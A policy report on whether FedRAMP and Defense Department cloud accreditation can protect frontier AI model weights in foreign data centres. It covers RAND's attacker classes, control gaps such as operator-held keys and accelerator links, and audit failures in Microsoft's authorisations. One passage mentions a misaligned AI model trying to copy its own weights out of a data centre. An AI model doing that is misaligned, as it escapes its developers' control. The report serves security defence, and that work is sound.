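# Can government cloud accreditation protect frontier AI model weights in foreign data centres?

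## What has to be protected, and from whom

Cloud accreditation is a government's formal decision, after an assessment, that a commercial cloud service may hold official data. The best-known scheme is the US Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets the assessment that cloud services need before federal agencies use them. Other governments run their own schemes.

AI developers and their partners are building very large data centres outside the United States, and some may hold frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists model weights among the assets at stake there, along with specialised chips, proprietary software and training data. Whether an accreditation meant for official data can protect weights in these data centres, and also let a government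 find out what the machines are doing, depends on what weights are and who might try to take them.

### Model weights

Developers train an AI model by feeding it data and adjusting the numbers that make it up until its answers improve. The finished numbers are the model's weights. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* quotes security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who describe them as "a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes running to trillions. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

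Nevo and Lahav belong to the team behind the fullest public study of how to protect weights, *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research organisation RAND (2024). It argues for protecting weights first because they cost far more to make than to use. Making them takes chips, data and unpublished research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

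The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this when someone runs a stolen copy on other computers.

The developer also cannot get the copy back. Nevo and Lahav point out that because copying leaves the original in place, a skilled intruder could take the weights without anyone noticing. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was "irreversibly leaked", and refers to press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. It can only train a better model and wait for the stolen one to fall behind, and the stolen one can still do the same harm. Much of ordinary security practice is about detecting,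 reporting, containing and repairing a breach after it happens, but safeguards for weights are valuable mostly for what they do before the copy leaves.

Frontier weights can reach terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. RAND therefore considers weights easier to guard than an architecture, which an engineer can memorise. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between weights, which a company can gather on a few secured servers, and research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

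Someone can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, they collect the model's outputs and train another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US security agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models. Guarding the data centre does little to prevent distillation, which needs only the outputs. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks, but a data centre's accreditation mainly concerns theft of the weights.

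### Confidentiality and purpose

Confidentiality means keeping weights from being copied, while purpose concerns knowing which computations the machines run and for whom. An operator can succeed at one and fail at the other. A data centre might guard every customer's files perfectly while one customer trains a model it is legally barred from training. A dishonest technician could also steal weights from a data centre that knows exactly who its customers are.

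The two aims can even conflict. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI chips that decrypt data only within the chip and can refuse access to the computer that hosts them. Such a chip would block a spy on the data centre's staff. It would also make it harder for honest staff to see what a customer is computing, so anyone checking the purpose of the work would need another kind of evidence.

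The term "unauthorised training run" belongs to the question of purpose. It covers three situations:

- A large training job for a barred customer. For example, a data centre in Malaysia trains a model for a Chinese developer although the chips' supplier never obtained the US licence that this use requires.
- A large training job by someone with no right to the machines. For example, an intruder takes over an administrator's account and trains a model on chips that another company has rented.
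- A large training job without a permission or report that the law requires. For example, a customer in good standing trains a model above the size at which a country demands notice, and sends none.

A barred customer, an intruder and an unreported run each call for different evidence. A barred customer may pay its bills and keep to its contract, so the operator has to find out who is behind the account. Customer records don't help against an intruder, because the customer on file is genuine and someone else is using its machines. In an unreported run, a known customer is using machines it is entitled to use, so the operator has to find out how large the job was.

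Recent US policy has concentrated on barred customers, whether or not anyone has stolen anything. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in south-east Asian data centres. A year later, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on the practice. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that data centres serving such customers must also identify their end users.

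### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. It sorted them into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, gaining difficult access to data or networks, entering physically, working through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods. RAND also warns that strength in one category, such as software security, does not make up for weakness in another, such as guards who can be bribed.

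The same study divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the resources available for a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the full definitions.

| Class | Rough size of one operation | Who fits |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority targets |
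| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

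Each security level is the protection a system needs against the class of the same number. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, and an SL2 system can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks by professionals. An SL3 system can likely also thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The top states can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. RAND says only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most of the strongest states' top-priority attacks.

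The wording is weaker for the highest levels with good reason. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are informed judgements about likely outcomes, and RAND presents its lists of measures as benchmarks, not a complete standard.

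Later work builds on the 2024 framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend it to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors, and rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from the new ones. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, turn SL5 into a draft set of requirements. They also add a threat outside RAND's five classes, a misaligned AI model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) that might try to copy itself out. They treat it as a kind of insider. Their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat, though they expect defences against states to cover much of it.

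In most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes that a foreign government is trying to take the weights in secret. For a foreign data centre, this assumption matters more than any of RAND's scores. RAND warns that organisations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. Such a service doesn't need to smuggle anyone across a border, and its government may control the police, the power supply and the telephone network.

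### Operator, tenant and host state

RAND addressed its measures to AI developers, but a developer that rents space abroad does not control all the doors, guards and cables, so someone else has to carry out some of those measures. In this report, the operator is the company that runs the data centre, the tenant is the customer that uses its computers, and the host state is the country where the data centre is located.

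Data centres commonly have separate operators and tenants, both in the United States and abroad. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the AI chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. When OpenAI runs its models on the campus planned for Abu Dhabi, however, it is an American tenant on a foreign-led site. The host state is the United Arab Emirates, and G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium with US partners that is building the campus, which has a planned capacity of five gigawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), names OpenAI among the international partners on which the Gulf projects depend.

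These roles can overlap in real contracts, since a partner in the consortium may also be a customer. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after the war with Iran, the UAE began to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. The parties would stay the same, but an assessor would have to visit more buildings.

Brookings expects the risk to depend on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, what work the company does there, and how closely the host state's aims match those of the United States. It also notes that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data. A tenant can choose its operator and negotiate the contract, but it has no similar control over the host state's law.

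### Why policymakers reach for accreditation

Accreditation appeals to policymakers largely because it already exists. Providers know the process, independent firms do the testing, and the requirements are written down, so a government can cite them in a contract or licence, as US officials have tried to do for chip exports. A standard designed for model weights would need all of this created from scratch, and the data centres are already being built.

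Thiergart and colleagues made a similar choice when they drafted protections for model weights as an overlay, a list of additions and changes, on NIST SP 800-53. This is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of individual security requirements, called controls, and FedRAMP draws its own controls from it. They chose this approach because high-security organisations already rely on the catalogue and could easily adopt the additions, and because an overlay shows exactly what is new. NIST is preparing its own overlays for AI systems, and model weights are among the components it names.

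An overlay also implies that the existing list falls short. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the scheme's version for highly sensitive data, as one of several dozen items. By that standard, a FedRAMP High authorisation is part, but far from all, of what a system needs to protect against ordinary state espionage.

Under FedRAMP, an outside firm does the testing, though the cloud provider usually pays for it. The SL5 draft has no equivalent. Under its rules for buildings, a chief security officer or the site's own security manager accredits the facility. A government with doubts about a foreign operator would be unlikely to accept that operator's signature as proof.

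## What a FedRAMP assessment checks

*Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), the White House memorandum behind the current programme, limits FedRAMP to cloud services that handle federal information on an agency's behalf. A data centre where an AI developer trains and runs its own models for private customers may hold no such information. In that case, its operator need not go through FedRAMP unless a contract or an export licence requires it, and some steps of the procedure are poorly suited to such a data centre.

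Providers can take one of two routes. The older route, Rev5, uses controls from the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue. The faster route, 20x, which FedRAMP announced in 2025, relies more on automated checks. FedRAMP rewrote the rules for both in June 2026. It will begin enforcing them in January 2027, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*. So far only Rev5 is open to companies that run their own buildings and machines, so it matters most for a foreign data centre.

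### Rating the data and choosing a baseline

Under the federal standards FIPS 199 and FIPS 200, the agency first rates the harm that would follow if the information it plans to store were leaked or altered, or became unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three sets the impact level of the agency's whole system.

FedRAMP describes the rating as a judgement about potential harm to the agency. Theft of model weights would mainly harm the developer and, if the thief misused the model, the public. An agency that only buys access to a model's answers might reasonably rate its own data as low or moderate, even though the weights on the same machines need far stronger protection.

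The impact level determines the baseline, the set of controls that a service must address. FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines (2026) contain 155 controls at the low level, 322 at moderate and 409 at high, including enhancements, which are numbered additions to a basic control. Counts from before 2026 are one higher at each level, because FedRAMP dropped the control on planning fixes for known weaknesses. NIST's full catalogue has 1,014 controls and enhancements in 20 families, according to FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, so even the high baseline includes only about 40% of them.

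Many controls also contain blanks. The control on reviewing logs, for example, leaves open how often someone must review them and what counts as unusual activity. FedRAMP used to fill in many of these blanks, but the 2026 rules leave most of them to the provider. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* gives no interval for log review and refers providers to general rules on detecting vulnerabilities. Two data centre operators with the same baseline can therefore make quite different commitments, so a tenant has to read the values each one chose.

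### Drawing the boundary

The provider next lists the systems the assessment will cover, and the assessor and the agency examine the list. The authorisation boundary encloses these systems, and the assessor does not test anything outside it. The 2026 rules replace the older boundary method with the "minimum assessment scope", which covers the systems likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security.

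FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to document how it uses each relevant third-party resource, why it needs that resource, and what it does to limit the harm to federal data if the supplier fails. Since November 2026, the public FedRAMP Marketplace has also listed these resources for each service and marked which ones have their own certification, so a tenant can check them before signing a contract (FedRAMP, 2026).

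An assessment's scope depends on where federal data is handled, so it may exclude the systems that hold model weights. An operator might have a certified government cloud in one data hall and rent accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, to developers in the next. The operator can leave the second hall out of the assessment if that hall handles no federal data and cannot affect the first. Anyone relying on the certification would have to check that the assessed scope includes the rooms and machines that will hold the weights.

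### The written record and the independent test

The provider then explains how it meets each control. For years, providers did this in a system security plan, a long document with many appendices. The 2026 rules replace the plan with a shorter overview and a "Security Decision Record", in a format that software can read. FedRAMP reasons that an agency needs to know what the provider has decided and done more than what it plans to do. The provider must check the package within the seven days before applying, and it remains responsible for its accuracy even if a consultant wrote it.

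An independent firm, which FedRAMP must have recognised, examines whether each of the cloud provider's security controls is in place, works as intended and produces the desired result. Assessors read documents and configurations, interview staff and test the controls. FedRAMP tells them to check the provider's explanations through their own research and technical review, and to report disagreements plainly. At the moderate and high levels, the baseline also includes penetration tests by an independent team and red-team exercises, in which specialists imitate a real attacker.

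For Class B and above, the assessor must have finished the assessment no more than three months before the application. If the assessment is three to nine months old, the assessor can review what has changed instead of starting again.

### Known weaknesses, the agency's decision and monitoring

An assessment nearly always finds weaknesses, and a service can pass without fixing all of them. Providers used to list the unfixed ones in a "plan of action and milestones", with a remedy and a date for each. FedRAMP abolished these plans in 2026 because providers mostly used them to leave weaknesses unfixed for a long time. Providers now keep a list of accepted weaknesses instead. That list may be the most useful part of the package for someone judging a data centre, because a weakness that is tolerable for an agency's email might be intolerable for model weights.

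An official at the agency reads the package and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the agency's use. This decision is the authorisation to operate. FedRAMP's director decides only whether a service has earned the FedRAMP label, and FedRAMP accepts no risk for the agency. By law, other agencies must then presume that the assessment is adequate for their use, although an agency can ask for more if it shows a "demonstrable need" or finds the package seriously deficient.

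No one obviously plays this official's role for private weights. A service without an agency sponsor can seek a certification signed by FedRAMP's director, but Young's memorandum reserves this option for services that a number of agencies already use widely or could be expected to use. A foreign data centre that serves only AI developers hardly fits that description. Even if the data centre were certified, the developer would still have to decide, as an agency normally does, whether this level of risk is acceptable for these weights.

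After certification, the provider must keep producing evidence. FedRAMP now calls this "ongoing certification", because people had come to equate the old name, continuous monitoring, with vulnerability scans. The provider reports on changes, weaknesses and incidents, and an independent firm assesses it again each year. Under the preview rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), agencies must review each report and tell FedRAMP about concerns. A provider that fails to meet its own duties can lose its certification.

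### The controls that matter for weights

The baselines cover 18 of the catalogue's 20 control families. Some of these, such as contingency planning, have little to do with theft. The table shows the main controls that could protect weights. Each level includes all the controls in the columns to its left.

| Area | Low (155 controls) | Added at moderate (322) | Added at high (409) |
|---|---|---|---|
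| Access | Account management, enforcement of permissions, multi-factor login | Least privilege, separation of duties, limits on where information may flow | Limits on the privileges of running software, control of encrypted flows |
| Encryption | Stored data, data in transit, key management | Backups, mobile devices | Log records |
| Logging and monitoring | Event logs, log review, system monitoring | Records of administrators' actions, checks for covert copying | Logs on separate machines, proof of who did what, prevention of copying out |
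| Staff | Screening, access agreements, insider-threat training | Extra screening for specially protected information | Insider-threat response, screening of developers |
| Buildings | Entry permits, entry controls, visitor records | Protection of cables, alarms and surveillance | Separate control of access to the machines |
| Supply chain | Supplier risk plan, inspection and authenticity of components | Supplier reviews | Tamper detection, signed software and firmware |

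The move from the low to the moderate baseline matters a great deal for weights. Moderate adds least privilege, the principle that people should have only the access their job requires, and requires a record of administrators' use of their special powers. The high baseline adds a control on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of a system. Even a low-level service has to encrypt stored data, so a tenant can learn very little about a service's level from the provider's statement that it uses encryption.

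A control can also require less than its name suggests. FedRAMP requires staff screening at every level, but the provider chooses much of what it involves. At the moderate and high levels, providers must mark the accounts of contractors and foreign nationals so that others can recognise them, but this does not keep foreign nationals away from the machines. In a data centre abroad, the mark might apply to most of the staff.

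FedRAMP made its encryption rules more flexible in 2026. US agencies use a standard called FIPS 140 to establish that an encryption product does what its maker claims. FedRAMP still expects providers to use products that meet this standard for sensitive data, but not for other data, and it no longer assumes that all of an agency's data is sensitive. Providers must document where they use these products, and the agency judges whether that is enough. A developer would need to make the same judgement about its weights, since the provider could have classed the part of the system that holds them as less sensitive.

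### Certification classes and the 20x route

In 2026 FedRAMP also replaced the level names for cloud services with certification classes. Class B roughly corresponds to the old low level, Class C to moderate and Class D to high. Class A is a new entry level. Agencies still use low, moderate and high to rate their own systems.

| Class | Closest old name | Rev5 controls | What FedRAMP presumes it is adequate for |
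|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | No full baseline | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk |
| B | Low | 155 | Most low-impact systems |
| C | Moderate | 322 | Most low- and moderate-impact systems |
| D | High | 409 | Most systems at any impact level |

FedRAMP also presumes that Classes B and C are adequate for some more sensitive systems if the agency adds suitable safeguards of its own.

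FedRAMP warns that the classes are "not aligned to how secure a cloud service offering is". A class describes how much evidence the provider has agreed to supply, how often and in what detail. Supplying that evidence costs money, and FedRAMP notes that some companies with excellent security choose Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. Schellman, a firm that carries out FedRAMP assessments, reports FedRAMP's view that a Class B system can be more secure than a Class D one.

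This makes a class a poor shortcut for judging a data centre, though it is still informative. Under Rev5, a Class D provider must account for all 409 controls in its record, and an independent firm must assess them. A tenant or licensing official therefore has far more evidence to examine at Class D than at Class B, but they still have to examine it. A rule that accepts any Class D data centre as safe for weights would use the class for the purpose FedRAMP warns against.

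On the 20x route, providers show results against "Key Security Indicators", such as whether they restrict network traffic and automate account management. At Class C, a provider must run at least two automated checks for every indicator and supply six months of results. At Class D, the rules call for four checks and 18 months. New services can meet the history requirement by setting up the measurements and agreeing to maintain them. Continuous results could reveal a control that fails between annual assessments, which a written description cannot do.

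The 20x route is still new. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a Class C certification under the full 20x rules. The cybersecurity firm 360 Advanced (2026) was the independent assessor. OpenAI's ChatGPT and about a dozen other services already had Class C certifications from an earlier pilot. Nearly 100 products were in the process, including some from Anthropic, but no service had earned a 20x Class D certification.

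None of this has tested 20x on a data centre. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a proposal from September 2026, explains that the programme built 20x for services hosted on infrastructure that already had a Rev5 certification. FedRAMP plans to include a path for companies with their own physical infrastructure in its 2027 rules, and hopes to reuse commercial certifications that data centres already hold. The proposal would also add indicators on foreign ownership, control or influence to Class D, which could matter a great deal for an operator in the Gulf or south-east Asia. However, the assessment firm Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026) reports that FedRAMP has postponed the Class D pilot to January 2027.

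FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, although existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028. If FedRAMP keeps to that date and the delayed path for data centre operators is not open by then, new operators would have no route to certification until it opens.

### Defense Department impact levels

The US Defense Department sets impact levels for clouds that hold its data, and these add further controls to FedRAMP's. Impact level 4 (IL4) is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. IL5 is for more sensitive unclassified information, including data in national security systems, and IL6 is for information classified up to Secret.

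The Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP are modest at IL4 and much larger at IL5 and IL6. For the logging family, *DoD SRG vRev 5*, an unofficial reference tool from myctrl.tools, lists 27 controls in both FedRAMP's high baseline and the high version of IL4, 35 in IL5 and 37 in IL6. All three impact levels also include the department's own requirements on where data is located, who the provider's staff are and how administrators connect to the system.

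Several of the controls added at IL5 address insiders and physical intruders, who are a concern for people protecting weights. Testers try to get into the building. The provider must be able to record user sessions and must keep out unauthorised hardware, and two people must approve certain changes to the logs. IL6 extends the two-person rule to selected actions outside the logs, and it adds security clearance and citizenship requirements for people who maintain classified systems. FedRAMP's high baseline has none of these. An operator abroad could adopt most of the IL5 measures, but it could hardly meet IL6's citizenship rules with local technicians.

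### Following a weights file

Suppose a US developer rents accelerators from an operator abroad that holds a Rev5 Class D certification, and that the assessed scope includes the rented machines. The developer installs its own software and uploads a weights file.

Cloud providers and their customers divide responsibility for security, which is called shared responsibility. In FedRAMP's example, the operator of a government platform looks after the underlying system, while customers manage the applications they run on it. FedRAMP also covers a cloud host but not the independent software that a customer installs there. By the same logic, a data centre operator is responsible for the building, network and machines, and an AI developer for its software and accounts, though the contract can change the details.

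| Where the weights are | Main controls | Operator's part | Tenant's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the way to the site | SC-8(1), encryption in transit; SC-7, boundary protection | Guard the network's edge | Encrypt the file before sending it |
| In storage | SC-28(1), encryption at rest; SC-12, key management; AC-3, access enforcement | Encrypt disks, guard the room, wipe discarded disks | Decide who may read the file |
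| In a server's main memory | SC-39, process isolation; SI-16, memory protection; AC-6(9), records of privileged actions | Keep customers apart, log administrators' actions | Secure its own software and accounts |
| In accelerator memory | SC-4, shared resources; SR-11, component authenticity; SI-7, firmware integrity | Install genuine chips, protect their firmware, clear memory between customers | Control which jobs load the weights |
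| On the way out | SI-4(18), covert exfiltration; SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration | Watch and restrict traffic leaving the site | Watch for copying through its own accounts |

The upload is the easiest part to protect, and FedRAMP's controls address this risk well. The developer can encrypt the weights file before it leaves the United States, so the operator and the host state's telephone company carry only data they can't read.

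The baseline requires encryption and key management for stored data, but an operator can meet both requirements while holding the keys itself, and its staff may then be able to read the weights. NIST's catalogue includes an enhancement, SC-12(6), under which the customer keeps physical control of the keys when an outside provider encrypts its data. None of FedRAMP's baselines includes it, so the developer has to secure this protection in its contract.

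Ordinary software decrypts the weights before computing with them, which leaves readable weights in the server's memory. FedRAMP's memory controls keep one program or customer from reading another's memory. No control in the high baseline specifically requires confidential computing, which shields memory from the server's operator, so an administrator with enough privileges on the server could still reach the weights. The high baseline requires a record of what that administrator does, but the weights may already have been stolen by the time someone reads it.

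The gap is widest at the accelerators. The control on shared resources should prevent the next customer from finding parts of a model left in a chip's memory, but the baselines do not mention accelerator memory. They also do not mention the very fast links between accelerators, which carry data constantly because a frontier model is too large for one chip and has to be spread over many. One assessor might treat those links as a network and test whether they are encrypted, while another might treat a whole rack as a single machine and never look at them. Both could report that the operator had met the control on data in transit.

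FedRAMP's specific criteria for AI services do not close this gap, because they do not mention theft of the provider's own weights. When FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritise conversational AI services, it required them to guarantee that what a model learned from a customer's data would not leave that customer's environment without permission. This requirement protects an agency from a provider that trains on the agency's data.

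Two controls address the last stage, when a copy might leave the site. At both the moderate and high levels, the operator must analyse traffic for covert copying, and at high it must also prevent such copying. Model weights are large enough that a theft should stand out as terabytes of unexpected traffic. But developers also move weights between sites for legitimate reasons, and encrypt them when they do. The operator can't tell an approved transfer from a theft unless the developer tells it which transfers to expect. The baseline also sets no limit on how much data may leave in a day.

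The same controls give only indirect evidence about the purpose of the work. Logs can show which account used a machine. At the moderate level and above, the provider must also monitor accounts for unusual use, which might expose an intruder, but a tenant that trains a model on its rented machines every day would look normal. No control in the baseline specifically requires the operator to find out whether the tenant is training a model, how large the job is, or whom it is for.

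## How well the assessments are carried out

A control protects weights only if someone tests it properly. Journalists and government auditors have examined how FedRAMP and the Defense Department run their assessments. In the most detailed account, a Microsoft product passed although reviewers never received the evidence they had asked for.

### The Microsoft GCC High authorisation

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data, including information whose leak could cause severe or catastrophic harm. In March 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica published a history of GCC High's authorisation, based on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

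The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft and then the department's own staff had evaluated it. The package reached FedRAMP that April for a final review. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for a data flow diagram for each service in GCC High, showing how data moves between servers and how the provider protects it on the way. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online.

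Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy. The paper left out where the system encrypts and decrypts data, so the reviewers could not check that it did this properly. FedRAMP then supplied a template showing the detail it wanted. According to a former reviewer, Microsoft never provided that detail, and the review never got past Exchange. Members of the team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of information.

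The same gap would be serious for an AI developer, who can't tell which staff could copy the weights without knowing where decryption happens. According to people familiar with Microsoft's technology, its trouble came partly from decades-old code, so the operator of a new data centre should find such diagrams much easier to draw.

In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. He told Microsoft that his staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review, but still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorisation. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring was unconnected with the review.

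Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine other evidence from Microsoft. It finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

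FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, more than four and a half years after the package arrived. The team chose this mainly because several agencies already used the product and a refusal would affect them. It thought it better to authorise the product with conditions for continued oversight. FedRAMP attached a report that listed the deficiencies and warned agencies of unknown risks.

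Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where it could and met the conditions of the authorisation. It also said FedRAMP had never passed on the new team's findings. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the review, said something was always missing from the diagrams because FedRAMP had no standard for them. He also argued that FedRAMP should have accepted the judgement of an assessor it had approved. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said it had since strengthened the programme's oversight. The Justice Department declined to comment.

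The template weakens Bergin's complaint about standards, although FedRAMP can also be faulted for letting the review drag on for years while more agencies adopted the product. By both sides' accounts, FedRAMP approved the product without examining most of its services in detail.

### The digital escorts

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had "digital escorts", US personnel with security clearances, supervise the engineers. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing.

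Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the security plan that Microsoft had sent to the Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's IT agency, in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who asked for access. It did not mention that these personnel included foreigners working in other countries, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. An official could have taken "non-screened personnel" to mean American employees waiting for their background checks.

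The agency accepted the plan. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the firm it paid to assess its services, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew that foreign workers were involved. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department who had not known about the escorts, said officials had failed to ask the vendor exactly the right question.

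Microsoft had also used similar escorts outside the Defense Department. It confirmed to ProPublica that GCC, its lower-cost government cloud, had them. GCC High had them too, although the Justice Department barred non-citizens from helping to maintain its systems without a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it gave the Justice Department left out the foreign engineers, but said it had told officials about them before 2020.

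In July 2025, Microsoft announced that it would stop using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems, and it later stopped using them for other government systems. ProPublica reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never have access to the department's systems, but that the rules the department issued that September allow personnel from "non-adversarial countries" if their escorts are technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers must also log the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the engineer, and the commands and changes they make.

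An AI developer could ask for the same terms at a foreign data centre, where it can't expect all the staff to be American. Someone with the right skills would still have to read the logs.

### What government auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at a wider range of services in *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). It surveyed 24 agencies and 47 cloud providers, and examined authorisation files at four of the agencies. The table shows how many of the four fully met each requirement, with examples of what the others left out.

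| Part of the file | Agencies that fully met the requirement | Examples of what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of who is responsible for each control | 4 of 4 | Nothing |
| Security plan | 1 of 4 | The authorisation boundary, connections to other systems, descriptions of controls, the approver's name |
| Assessment report | 1 of 4 | A summary of test results |
| Plan for fixing weaknesses | 0 of 4 | The specific weakness, the person responsible, funding, dates |
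| Authorisation letter, with a copy to FedRAMP | 1 of 4 | The letter, or FedRAMP's copy |

The missing letters mattered because FedRAMP needs to know which agencies use a service so that it can warn them when the provider suffers an incident or loses its authorisation.

In the survey, 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP, and together they reported using 247 cloud services that it had not authorised. One agency accounted for 90 of them. A later audit, GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), found that the number of authorisations had grown by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023, but nine agencies still reported using unauthorised services. GAO also asked six agencies and 13 providers about the process. Agencies complained that some providers' documents were incomplete, and providers that assessors were inconsistent.

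The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) checked whether officials had reviewed the required documents for five military systems that ran on three commercial cloud services. All three services had the right authorisations, but none of the five responsible officials had reviewed all the documents, because they all believed that the FedRAMP and Defense Department authorisations had dealt with the risk. The Army's official did not know about the requirement, and the Marine Corps' official had never asked for the documents. Five systems are a small sample, though the auditors suspected that the problem was widespread.

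This finding undermines the division of labour FedRAMP depends on. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. The five officials assumed someone had already made that judgement. An export official who accepted a FedRAMP certificate for a foreign data centre without reading the file would make the same assumption.

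GSA's inspector general planned to examine how FedRAMP accredits its assessors. Early in the work, the auditors found problems in the programme office and audited that instead, leaving the question about assessors unanswered. GSA OIG's *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2019) criticised the office for an unclear mission and unmeasurable objectives. Several objectives concerned the number of authorised services or the speed of approval, but the goal of maintaining internal quality controls had no objective.

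The Energy Department's inspector general also found lapses in a review of 17 cloud systems at five locations between January 2021 and December 2022, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DOE Inspector General Finds Lapses in Cloud Computing Services Authorization, Monitoring*. Systems at two locations lacked the required approvals, and three locations had not completed the authorisation, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department watchdog finds agency cloud IT systems lacked appropriate authorizations*.

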